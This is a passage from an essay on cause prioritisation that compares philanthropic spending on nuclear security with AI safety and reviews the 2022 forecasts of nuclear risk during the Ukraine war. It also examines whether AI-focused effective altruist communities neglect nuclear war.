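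Small donations can also influence larger government budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million campaign had a 2 per cent chance of persuading Congress to restore the $185 million for a year. On average, it would bring $3.7 million back to nonproliferation. Toma knew of only two groups devoted to nuclear issues that lobbied or gave money to political candidates, and thought both had too little money to do it consistently. Grilo's calculation leaves out this influence because it treats a philanthropic dollar the same as any other dollar spent on the problem.

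### How much larger would the AI danger have to be?

The same reasoning can compare nuclear work with AI work. If doubling either field's spending would remove the same share of its danger, the next dollar does equal good in both fields when

AI danger / nuclear danger = AI spending / nuclear spending

| Spending counted | Nuclear | AI | AI danger must be larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $30 million | $351 million | 12 times |
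| Philanthropy, 2026 | $30 million | $1 billion | 33 times |
| 80,000 Hours' total for nuclear, Coefficient Giving for AI | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 time |

The last row overstates the case for AI because it leaves out spending by other donors, governments and AI companies' safety teams. Each extra billion dollars of this spending would raise the break-even ratio by one.

If only philanthropic spending in 2026 counts, nuclear work is clearly the better buy for someone who cares about people alive today, since AI is only 1.2 times as dangerous to them in the middle case. Nuclear work is also the better buy on the tournament's forecasts, which put the risk of extinction from AI about five times higher than the risk from nuclear war. AI work is the better buy on Ord's figures, but only by a factor of three, even though they put the existential risk from AI a hundred times higher. If government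 money counts in full, AI work has a much bigger advantage on Ord's figures and is also the better buy on the tournament's forecasts, unless total spending on AI safety is above about $5 billion.

The growth of AI funding has therefore changed which cause some donors should prefer, even if their view of the risks hasn't changed. In 2024, when Coefficient Giving's total was $168 million, the break-even ratio was below six. Someone who thought AI was ten times as dangerous as nuclear war should have preferred AI work then but, counting only philanthropic funding, should prefer nuclear work now.

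All of this assumes that money is equally useful in both fields at a given level of spending, which may undervalue nuclear work at the moment. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that the consortium's first round awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Reviewers had not yet compared those proposals with one another, so some may be weaker than "promising" implies, and some of the rejected groups may have found money elsewhere. Still, the gap suggests that the nuclear field could quickly use several times what the consortium gives it. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, names staff time as the main limit on its impact and says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. Until more people join those fields, extra money may achieve less there than in nuclear work, though an extra skilled person may achieve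 more.

Grilo prefers estimates for particular projects to arguments from spending totals. He quotes an estimate by Christian Ruhl, who studied nuclear risk for Founders Pledge, that doubling spending on nuclear security would save a life for about $1,550. That is roughly three times as cost-effective as the charities GiveWell recommends for saving lives in poor countries. At that price, doubling philanthropy from $30 million a year would have to save about 19,000 lives a year on average. The middle case implies about 2.2 million expected deaths a year from nuclear war, so the extra money would have to remove nearly 1 per cent of the danger. An extra $1 billion a year for AI safety would have to remove about a quarter of the AI danger to save lives as cheaply.

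Nobody could tell whether a donor had achieved the one per cent. The estimate depends on a judgement about how well nuclear philanthropy works, and MacArthur's evaluation is one of the few attempts to find out.

### Did MacArthur have good reasons to leave?

A field can be short of money because donors have overlooked it or because they have tried it and been disappointed. If MacArthur left because it was disappointed, other donors have reason for caution as well as an opportunity. In 2020 the charity adviser SoGive asked experts whether new donors should step in. Most said yes, though several of them worked for organisations that depended on such donors. A minority thought MacArthur had kept funding work that wasn't succeeding, and that losing some organisations might make room for new ideas.

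The evaluation doesn't support so harsh a verdict. It judged whether one strategy would reach two very demanding goals by fixed dates, and it warned against applying the findings to the wider nuclear field. Ending the production of weapons material required cooperation from governments whose relations were worsening. In 2018, halfway through the bet, the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. A more modest programme with the same grantees might have met its goals. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* points out that the board had significant evidence of its grantees' impact when it decided to leave. The association was one of those grantees, but ORS Impact's findings agree with it on that point.

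Nearly every large success in nuclear security requires a government to act, and often two governments that distrust each other. Donors can prepare proposals, but they can't create the political conditions for adopting them. With New START gone and no successor under negotiation, the next few years could be as discouraging as the ones that drove MacArthur out. Longview responds by funding proposals that officials can use when the politics changes. That seems sensible, but donors might be unable to tell a good programme from a useless one for a decade.

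MacArthur's best evidence comes from a time when the politics did change. It credits its grantees with many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. It also paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles in 1987 and take joint measurements. John Holdren, a MacArthur board member who later advised President Obama on science, doubts that anyone else would have funded the trip. Krepon goes further in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, saying that nuclear specialists have achieved more with less money than people working on any other problem of similar difficulty.

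These accounts come from people who gave or received the money, and it is hard to know what would have happened without it. Leaders in Washington and Moscow already had strong reasons to secure Soviet weapons in 1991. But MacArthur's $550 million over four decades is less than 0.5% of what the nuclear states spent on their weapons in 2025. If the grants made a programme like Nunn–Lugar even slightly more likely or better, they could have been an excellent investment.

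Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. Nearly 500 applications to the consortium suggest that many people still want to do this work, but the number of applications doesn't show how many of the best specialists have already left. If those specialists are leaving, money given soon is worth more than money given later, because someone with twenty years of contacts in Moscow or Beijing takes about that long to replace.

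### Limiting a war after the first strike

Some nuclear work may be far more neglected than the rest. *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* (Ruhl, 2023) divides nuclear projects by whether they would take effect before or after the first use of a nuclear weapon, the "boom" on a timeline. Treaties, peace campaigns and efforts to stop the spread of weapons are to the left of it. Efforts to keep a small nuclear war from growing, end it, and feed people afterwards are to the right.

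Ruhl argues that donors should care most about the largest wars, since one that killed a billion people would be 10,000 times as bad as a terrorist attack that killed 100,000. Nobody knows which projects work best, so he suggests spreading money across strategies that would fail in different circumstances. In the Peace and Security Funding Map's grant data, he found that at most one dollar in thirty paid for work on what happens after the first use of a nuclear weapon. That was about $17 million between 2012 and 2022, against more than $500 million for prevention. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert Ruhl interviewed, would be surprised if the share were even that high.

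A little arithmetic helps to explain why this could matter:

chance of an all-out war = chance of first use × chance that it escalates

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of first use this century and a 25 per cent chance that it leads to an all-out war. The chance of an all-out war is then 5 per cent. Cutting either of the first two probabilities by a tenth lowers that chance to 4.5 per cent, so both cuts are equally good at preventing an all-out war. If work to prevent first use and work to prevent escalation respond to money in the same way, and one receives a thirtieth as much, the next dollar spent on it does thirty times as much to prevent an all-out war. Preventing first use still has the advantage of stopping smaller nuclear wars too.

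But there may be good reasons for the neglect. One reader of Ruhl's essay doubted that philanthropists could influence escalation, because in wartime a few people make the decisions under extreme pressure. Ruhl accepts that this may be the biggest problem, but thinks such a neglected subject should still have some easy gains. He suggests studying how to contain a war with North Korea, how enemies could signal that they want to stop, and how escalation might work among three large nuclear powers rather than two. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already plans for what happens if deterrence fails. Acton sees that as a reason for outsiders to work on the subject, since it is easier to change a policy that officials are already thinking about.

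Politics also explains part of the neglect. According to Acton, people on the left avoid the subject because the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled might be used to argue for new low-yield weapons, while people on the right don't want to look like Dr Strangelove. A donor can't judge from either reason whether the work would succeed.

Grilo objected that a count of past grants misses what governments would spend once a nuclear war began. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a full-scale war in a year and $1 trillion of spending if it happened, the expected amount is $1 billion a year, about sixty times what donors spent on such work in a decade. The objection is fair for work on growing food under darkened skies, because people would have months to spend money on the problem. It is much weaker for work on stopping escalation, which might take hours, too little time for a government to commission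 a study of how to signal restraint to China.

Donors have begun to respond. Of the consortium's first 12 projects, one will run wargames on the effects of limited nuclear strikes, another will look for ways to halt escalation after first use, and a third will model the consequences of nuclear war. These three projects received $1.82 million, a third of the round. Ruhl's ratio of thirty to one therefore probably no longer describes these donors' spending, though the sums are still tiny.

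### Work that could make war more likely

Plans for limiting a nuclear war might make leaders more willing to start one. If officials believe a war would stay small, or shelters and food stores would let their country survive it, the taboo against using nuclear weapons may weaken. Ruhl replies that wars can begin by accident, whatever leaders believe, and that shelters could also make an attacker less sure of success.

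By the earlier formula, preparation that lowers the chance of escalation by a tenth would still raise the chance of all-out war if it made first use more than 11 per cent likelier. Any increase in first use would also make small nuclear wars more common. A quiet study of crisis communications seems unlikely to have that large an effect on a president's decisions. A national shelter programme might, particularly if a rival took it as a sign that the country was preparing to strike first.

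Prevention work can also backfire. James Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist at Johns Hopkins University whom Ruhl cites, warns that we often don't know whether a proposal such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk. Better monitoring can reassure a rival or help it pick targets. In its second call, the consortium asks applicants working on transparency to explain why their project would not accidentally increase the danger.

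This uncertainty reduces the value of an apparent bargain to a donor. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk of war by 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.2 per cent, so it must cost one-fifth as much to match a project that reliably achieves the full 1 per cent. AI safety research has a similar problem, since a method that makes AI systems more dependable also makes them easier to sell and may speed up the race to build them. A comparison of the two fields therefore has to discount both for the chance of doing harm, and nobody has a good estimate of either discount.

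## How did AI-focused risk communities respond to nuclear threats over Ukraine?

People who prioritize AI risk over nuclear risk usually compare the two over a century. In 2022, some of them had to decide whether a nuclear attack in the next month was likely enough to justify leaving home. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert three days later. According to CSIS's *Six Days in October*, Russia used its early threats to warn Western armies to stay out of the war. From September, Russian officials also threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend the parts of Ukraine that Russia was annexing.

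Starting on 5 March 2022, Metaculus asked a team of professional forecasters whether Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, in a NATO country or in the United States (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). People on the Effective Altruism Forum were already discussing whether to move. One user and a few friends considered working from Morocco for a while.

### Ten hours of life

The estimate that drew the most argument came from the forecasting group Samotsvety. On 10 March, Samotsvety (2022) published the combined views of eight forecasters, five of them its own members, on the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. It chose London because the city seemed an especially likely target and many effective altruists live there. The forecasters multiplied four probabilities:

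0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

A well-informed resident's risk of dying in a nuclear strike on central London depends on four probabilities: that a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO kills at least one person, that a weapon then hits central London, that the resident fails to leave beforehand, and that someone still there dies.

The result is 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an average loss of about 10 hours. Samotsvety didn't recommend evacuating because it thought the lost work and inconvenience would outweigh that.

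The individual forecasts behind the average ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. Samotsvety left out the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest. If it had kept them, the result would have been 3.1 micromorts instead of 24, because its method of averaging gives a very low answer a lot of influence.

### A nuclear specialist's reply

Sixteen days after the original post, Scoblic (2022), in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, put the risk about 15 times higher than the forecasters had. J. Peter Scoblic studies nuclear strategy at the think tank New America and worked on the Senate's approval of New START. He worked on the reply with Josh Rosenberg, from Philip Tetlock's research team, to identify where a specialist disagreed with the forecasters.

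| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed residents fail to escape | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| People still there die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Total chance of death | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic added a step to reach his first figure, multiplying a 5 per cent chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year by a 25 per cent chance that such a war would turn nuclear. The result, 1.25 per cent a year, is close to Samotsvety's 0.8 per cent. The two sides disagreed much more about what would happen after the first nuclear weapon exploded.

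One of the oldest disputes in nuclear strategy is whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had started. Scoblic thought the estimate of an 18 per cent chance of a strike on London rested on the assumption that they probably could. Samotsvety replied that a question can be open without each answer being 50 per cent likely. The war might be a one-off accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe, or escalate further. Someone who knew nothing else would give each outcome a 25 per cent chance, and Russia's fear of losing Moscow should make an attack on London less likely than that.

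Scoblic answered that the possible outcomes could be listed differently. Someone could split containment into one battlefield, one region, all of Ukraine, and Ukraine with its neighbours, and each added outcome would make escalation look less likely. He seems right. The probability depends on how the outcomes are listed, so ignorance alone can't determine it. The estimate has to come from knowledge of how governments behave in a nuclear war, and nobody has much of that.

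Some of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave at an early warning, as Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours planned to do, while Scoblic pictured people trying to get out after nuclear weapons had exploded in Europe. Replacing his 70 per cent chance of failing to escape with Samotsvety's 25 per cent lowers his total to about 130 micromorts, still more than five times theirs.

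Each side also caught a mistake. Samotsvety had thought Rodriguez's figure of 0.38 per cent a year was too high, partly because of "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but it linked to a page about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Samotsvety pointed out that a geometric mean of Rodriguez's estimates would give only 0.13 per cent, and Scoblic agreed that this would lower his own figure a little.

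When a reader asked whether he was avoiding big cities, Scoblic said he still lived a few blocks from the White House and would happily attend a conference in London. He expected conventional fighting to come first and give some warning. The advice was therefore the same even though estimates of the risk differed fifteenfold.

He also complained that counting nuclear war in lost hours makes it sound like losing time to a short daily nap and would put policymakers off. One reader replied that the post was never meant for policymakers. The reader had used it to advise friends and relatives on when to leave town, and hours were a sensible unit for that purpose.

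### The October forecasts

By autumn, Ukraine had retaken much of the territory it had lost earlier in the year, and Putin was talking about nuclear weapons again. On 3 October, Samotsvety published new estimates from seven forecasters, now starting with the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

| Step | If each step takes up to a month | If each step takes up to a year |
|---|---|---|
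| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The seven answers on nuclear use within a year ranged from 0.5 to 42 per cent. The group also directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October at 0.066 per cent, over three times the result of multiplying the probabilities of the monthly steps. The direct estimate should have been lower than that result, since the steps could continue past October. Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, considered a threefold discrepancy fairly normal for events this unlikely.

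Most other forecasts of nuclear use were lower, though they covered different periods. Metaculus gave a 7 per cent chance of a detonation in Ukraine before 2023. Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave a 6 per cent chance of Russian use in 2022. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Micromorts* repeats one superforecaster group's estimate of 9.1 per cent for a detonation anywhere in Europe by the end of April 2023.

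Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was far more worried. That October he put the chance of an imminent all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia at one in six:

30% × 80% × 70% ≈ 17%

He argued that Putin could not survive a clear defeat and that the West would not let Russia keep what it had annexed. He thought this left either a compromise or nuclear use in Ukraine, and he put the chance of nuclear use at 30 per cent. If that happened, he thought NATO would probably attack Russian forces with conventional weapons (80 per cent), and that retaliation would then probably grow into a full nuclear war (70 per cent).

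As with Scoblic, most of Tegmark's disagreement with Samotsvety was about escalation. His estimate of the chance of first use was about twice Samotsvety's figure for the year. But he thought first use had a 56 per cent chance of ending in all-out war, while Samotsvety gave only a 9.6 per cent chance to any spread of nuclear conflict beyond Ukraine.

One commenter put the probabilities of Tegmark's steps at 10, 25 and 8 per cent, which multiply to 0.2 per cent, about one-eightieth of his answer. The commenter noted that Russia had responded mildly to the attack on its bridge to Crimea and that the United States had carefully avoided fighting Russia directly. The Swift Centre, another forecasting group, fell between Tegmark and the commenter on how NATO would respond. Its forecasters, in *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, gave a 58 per cent chance that a NATO country would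 enter Ukraine or its airspace offensively within 90 days, and an 11 per cent chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia.

### What American officials believed

On 6 October, President Joe Biden told Democratic donors that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. The Associated Press's *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022) treated this as an overstatement, but later accounts suggest he had more reason for alarm than the public knew.

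*Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024) reports that the United States had intercepted frequent conversations in the Russian military about using the nuclear arsenal. In one, a very senior commander discussed the logistics of detonating a weapon on the battlefield. But there was no sign that Russia was moving any weapons. The CIA warned that the chance of nuclear use might reach 50 per cent or more if Ukrainian troops broke through and seemed about to retake Crimea.

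The journalist Bob Woodward gives a similar figure for a different scenario. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, he reports that intelligence in late September pointed to a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the city of Kherson. American officials had earlier put the risk at 5 and then 10 per cent.

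In both accounts the 50 per cent depends on a Ukrainian success that had not yet happened, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the public forecasts. Suppose, with invented odds, that there was a 25 per cent chance of such a success and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear use without one. Then

chance of nuclear use = 25% × 50% + 75% × 5% ≈ 16%

That equals Samotsvety's figure for the year, so forecasters relying on public information may have reached estimates close to those of officials who had read the intercepts. A former senior American official had told Sempere there was a 20 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by the end of 2022. Sempere thought this too high at the time, but wrote in October that he regretted not deferring more.

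Russia withdrew from Kherson in November before Ukraine could surround its troops. That month CIA director William Burns met his Russian counterpart, who swore that Putin didn't intend to use a nuclear weapon. NBC Bay Area reported two years later that Burns still thought there had been "a genuine risk" that autumn.

The absence of a nuclear attack does not show whose forecast was best. Someone who gave nuclear use a 5 per cent chance thought no attack was 95 per cent likely, and someone who gave it 16 per cent thought no attack was 84 per cent likely. A reader who found the two forecasts equally credible beforehand should now favour the lower one by about 53 to 47. The reader would have to see around two dozen such crises, all ending without nuclear use, to favour it by 20 to 1. Even against Tegmark's 30 per cent for first use, the reader should favour the 5 per cent forecast by only 58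 to 42. Zvi, in *Ukraine Post #8*, had warned before the outcome that saying "I was right" about such estimates would mean nothing.

### When to leave

In October, Samotsvety advised people to leave large cities if Russia used even a small nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Many effective altruists had already planned to do so. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who belongs to the movement, expected them to overreact. In *Overreacting to current events can be very costly*, Piper (2022) recalled that people she knew had lost a lot of work and happiness by trying to avoid Covid. She also knew of a healthy young person who had died because they were too afraid of the virus to seek medical help.

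Samotsvety's figures offer a way to check Piper's argument. Its monthly estimates imply that, after a Russian nuclear attack in Ukraine, there would be a 0.36 per cent chance of a weapon soon hitting London. If 78 per cent of the people there died, someone who stayed whatever happened would lose about 1,200 hours of life on average. Someone with a 75 per cent chance of getting out in time, as Samotsvety had assumed in March, would lose about 300. Piper guessed that fleeing would mean losing between 100 and 1,000 hours. Leaving at once would therefore be better than staying whatever happened, but it might not be better than waiting for the next warning, which is the comparison she thought people were forgetting.

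She also suggested easier precautions, such as leaving San Francisco for Santa Rosa, a smaller city nearby with good internet, which she considered nearly as safe as the mountains. This is sound advice for avoiding a direct hit, but it would help much less in a nuclear winter.

A commenter on Piper's essay pointed out that there were many posts about leaving cities and "basically zero discussion" of how to make nuclear war less likely or protect large numbers of other people. Another user replied that nuclear policy is unusually closed to public influence and that some of it is too sensitive to discuss openly. The first commenter answered that people could still work on protecting others if a war came, since whatever reduces one person's risk can probably reduce it for thousands.

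The complaint was partly unfair, because specialists were addressing the movement on these questions. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast that March. Wiblin, its host, had booked her in January, before the invasion. Later that year, Belcher, Rohlfing and colleagues told an effective altruism conference which policies looked promising and how the movement's members could help (*Nuclear risk*, 2022). Still, the forecasters could produce an estimate in days, whereas influencing nuclear policy takes contacts and experience that few people in the movement had.

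They also made limited use of the specialists they did reach. Scoblic's review came after the March estimate was public. The October update left out the step he had recommended including, a conventional war between Russia and NATO. It also misreported his forecast of a nuclear exchange as 5 per cent a month, when he had put it at about 0.1 per cent a month. The 5 per cent was his forecast of a conventional war within a year.

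### What lasted after 2022

In October 2022, nuclear war could compete with AI for the effective altruism movement's attention. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum gave Piper's essay 281 points and Samotsvety's update 262, about as many as a critique of the basic case for AI risk received that month (285). In November, Russia's withdrawal from Kherson removed the most urgent trigger for nuclear use. FTX collapsed the same week, and Longview lost most of the money for its planned nuclear grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the month, and AI risk, which these communities had worried about for years, became front-page news.

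Forecasting was the most lasting part of the response. Rosenberg and Scoblic had used their post to announce what became the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though the war had little to do with its creation, since planning was already under way in March. In 2024, nuclear specialists gave a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate detonation anywhere before 2030, whereas Samotsvety had given 16 per cent for Ukraine alone in a single year. The two groups had different members, but the contrast suggests that forecasters saw the autumn of 2022 as a peak in the risk.

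There were also new calls for funding, including Ruhl's in 2023, but the main nuclear grant plans of 2022 were a response to MacArthur's departure rather than to the war.

Russia's threats continued in February 2024, when Putin warned that sending NATO troops to Ukraine could lead to a nuclear conflict. That September he said Russia would treat a conventional attack by any country as a joint attack if a nuclear power supported it, and he wrote this into Russia's nuclear doctrine in November. Burns found these later threats far less plausible than the danger in 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024), so a calmer response to them was reasonable. The end of New START in February 2026 was different because it removed a limit on arsenals regardless of who was winning in Ukraine.

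The largest donor in these communities still increased its AI safety commitments to over $1 billion a year by 2026. That could be consistent with taking the 2022 forecasts seriously. Samotsvety's October figures imply about a 1.6 per cent chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine, roughly four times Rodriguez's yearly estimate for a US–Russia war. Raising the risk to that level for one year increases the total risk over 78 years only from 25.7 to 26.6 per cent. If the war and the loss of arms control had instead doubled the risk in every year, the total would rise to about 45 per cent.

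## Do AI-focused risk communities neglect nuclear war?

People who accuse AI-focused communities of neglecting nuclear war often mean different things. Some think these communities spend too little money on the problem. Others think the communities listen too little to nuclear specialists, or that their moral theory makes billions of deaths look minor. Someone could accept any one of these complaints and reject the other two.

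### What effective altruists say they prioritise

The newest figures come from a 2024 survey in which about 1,850 effective altruists rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that AI risk and global health tied for first place, with about 70 per cent of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next. Nuclear security ranked below these four, and its average rating rose from 2018 to 2020 but fell from 2020 to 2024.

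The fall is surprising because Russia invaded Ukraine during those years. Pedersen and Moss suggest that the war contributed to the 2020 peak, but the war began in 2022. Since 2022 only AI risk and animal welfare have gained, so nuclear security seems to have declined along with most other causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that nuclear security reached its lowest level in 2024, but the full results report this only for climate change and mental health.

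*EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that nuclear security and mental health received the fewest votes for top priority from effective altruists in both 2018 and 2019. Still, at least half of the 2024 respondents thought every cause in the survey should get significant resources. Coefficient Giving's nuclear grants were hardly significant, averaging under $3 million a year when it made them.

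### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours once rated nuclear security a "second-highest priority area" (forum entry, *Nuclear security*). Its 2024 profile still recommended the work but called it less pressing than the charity's top problems. In March 2025, the charity announced that it would concentrate on AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030 (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*).

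Three months later, 80,000 Hours stopped treating nuclear weapons as a separate problem and included them under great power conflict, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* places great power conflict below AI, pandemics and a group of newer issues mostly related to AI, but above factory farming, global health and climate change.

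80,000 Hours' change of focus probably matters more than where it places nuclear war on its list. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says the charity will do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. The charity accepts that this makes other areas more neglected, and suggests that someone else could start an organisation for nuclear careers advice. It had earlier warned in a profile that around 40 per cent of staff at the agency that runs the American warhead programme could retire, and that few young people were entering the field.

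One critic complained that 80,000 Hours now acted as if it had finished comparing causes. Arden Koehler replied for the charity that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is reasonable, but the charity also admits that its views on other problems are unlikely to stay current. It has already changed its AI forecast and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, which leaves more years in which a nuclear war could happen first.

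It is also hard to say what would move nuclear war up the list. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the charity says it dropped numerical scores because they weren't the basis for its views and looked more precise than they were.

### Is longtermism to blame?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a detailed case that the moral theory is at fault. Both worked at university centres for existential risk, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism with the beliefs that technology could produce far better lives than ours and that more total happiness is always better.

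Cremer and Kemp are worried by definitions of existential risk like an early one by Bostrom, which counts any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, extinction in a nuclear war next year is in the same category as a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology. A war that kills billions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild. Cremer and Kemp think few people share this outlook, citing a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, only some of whom would be utilitarians.

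They also call the line between existential and merely catastrophic risks arbitrary, arguing that if economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, nobody can know which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said more bluntly that Ord gave nuclear war a much lower risk estimate than AI because he thought humanity would survive it, and that this gave his readers a reason to dismiss it.

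If Cremer and Kemp are right that nobody can tell which catastrophes would be permanent, a funder might treat every catastrophe as equally likely to be permanent and rank dangers only by the chance that they cause one. On the 2022 tournament's figures, nuclear war would then rank much closer to AI but not clearly above it, because the superforecasters' estimates would put nuclear war first and the specialists' would not. But this approach would ignore what people do know, such as how many warheads exist and which countries could still grow food after a nuclear war.

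But the distinction can become an excuse for not examining the risk of nuclear war. In *Nuclear safety/security*, Rockwell (2023) asked why effective altruists didn't give nuclear war a higher priority. One participant, Nathan Young, answered that the long-term future would probably be fine if even 1,000 to 10,000 people survived. Matt Lerner objected that people often assume this without defending it. Denkenberger argued that a population that small might take 100,000 years to recover. If supervolcanoes erupt about once every 30,000 years, there is a 96 per cent chance of at least one eruption in that time.

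Young replied that a city with enough food to support a million people for three days could support 1,000 people for 30 years, but it could support them for only about eight. Both were arguing about a case far worse than the largest nuclear winter in Xia's study, which leaves over a billion people alive. The mistake therefore matters little for the ranking, though it does support Lerner's complaint.

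Pedersen and Moss found that longtermist ideas were strongly linked to higher ratings of AI risk among effective altruists, but not to ratings of nuclear security. Longtermism therefore seems to widen the gap by raising the priority people give AI, rather than by making them dismiss nuclear war. These findings are only correlations, however, and two effects on the nuclear ratings could be cancelling out, since longtermists may worry more about catastrophes in general but less about those humanity could survive.

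Longtermism also has trouble explaining why biosecurity ranks above nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered diseases at 0.01 per cent, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war, so a longtermist who relied on them would have put nuclear war first. The specialists reversed the order, with 1 per cent for engineered diseases and 0.55 per cent for nuclear war. AI may have made such diseases easier to design since then, which is a fair reason to trust the specialists' order.

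80,000 Hours says AI and biological risks would plausibly still be its top problems if it ignored future generations and animals but expected transformative AI as soon as 2030. This is a good reply to the claim that AI ranks first only because of longtermism. It is a weaker defense of the wide margin between AI and nuclear war, because in the middle case for people alive today, AI is only 1.2 times as dangerous. In its nuclear profile, the charity also counts the effect of survivable wars on people now as a reason to work on the problem comparable to the existential risk. Longtermism therefore explains part of the margin, but a survey can't show whether longtermism is wrong.

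### A danger that already exists

Another criticism is that a known danger should take priority over a conjectured one. Young ranked AI higher but accepted part of this argument. He wrote that nuclear weapons exist, while the dangers from AI and engineered disease were much more speculative, and that he could therefore believe nuclear work should get more money.

David Manheim used the same history to argue the opposite. The world has gone several decades without another nuclear attack, and wealthy governments help maintain the norm against one. A newer technology has no such record, so there is less reason to think it stable. Laplace's rule gives a technology with 80 years without disaster a 1 in 82 chance of one next year, and a technology with three such years a 1 in 5 chance. The second figure is absurd as an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, so Manheim's argument shows only that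 a short record without disaster is weak evidence of safety.

The criticism is also weaker for extinction than for war, because it is conjecture that either AI or nuclear war would cause human extinction. Someone who wants to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions of people has better reason to prioritise nuclear war, which is a known danger.

### Friends in AI labs, strangers at Strategic Command

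Another criticism is that a narrow, technically minded community chooses problems that suit it. In Rockwell's discussion, Jackson Wagner came close to admitting this. Researchers at the leading AI companies go to some of the same parties as effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Wagner knew nobody at US Strategic Command or in China's missile forces. He guessed that this lack of contacts was the biggest immediate obstacle to nuclear work.

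Cremer and Kemp make the related point that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area and depends heavily on technology fortunes, and that its ideas resemble those popular in Silicon Valley. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Cremer called for breaking up the big funders and bringing in more academic disciplines.

It makes sense for people to work where they have influence. 80,000 Hours thinks someone may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, which could easily outweigh a difference between two causes. But the argument is partly circular, since effective altruists might have more influence on nuclear policy if they had taken it seriously from the start, as Wagner conceded. Members' professional backgrounds also don't explain all of the movement's choices, since global health and animal welfare rank near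 the top and neither is an obvious cause for programmers.

Without contact with specialists, well-meaning people can easily get nuclear policy wrong. Wagner gives the example of the "nuclear sponge". American missiles in remote silos would draw enemy warheads that might otherwise land elsewhere, so scrapping them could conceivably make a war deadlier, which an outsider who simply wants fewer weapons may never consider.

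Some evidence suggests that these communities undervalue nuclear expertise. Respondents to the 2024 survey were mildly sceptical of deferring to mainstream experts, and those who gave AI a high priority were more sceptical. But the question covered experts on most topics, not nuclear experts specifically. Samotsvety's mistake in reporting Scoblic's forecast during the Ukraine crisis is more direct evidence, though it is only one case.

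Michael Aird's list of reasons to work on nuclear risk is revealing here. Aird studied the subject with support from Rethink Priorities, whose project *Risks from Nuclear Weapons* set out to determine how much priority effective altruists should give it. He listed eight possible goals:

| What the work would achieve | Goals |
|---|---|
| Protect the long-term future from nuclear war | Prevent fairly direct damage, such as a nuclear winter that kills nearly everyone; prevent indirect damage, such as a lasting change in which countries dominate |
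| Help with other causes | Train people who later work on AI; gain credibility and contacts for the movement; learn lessons for governing AI; attract new members; correct the movement's own mistakes |
| Protect people in the near term | Prevent deaths and suffering from nuclear weapons |

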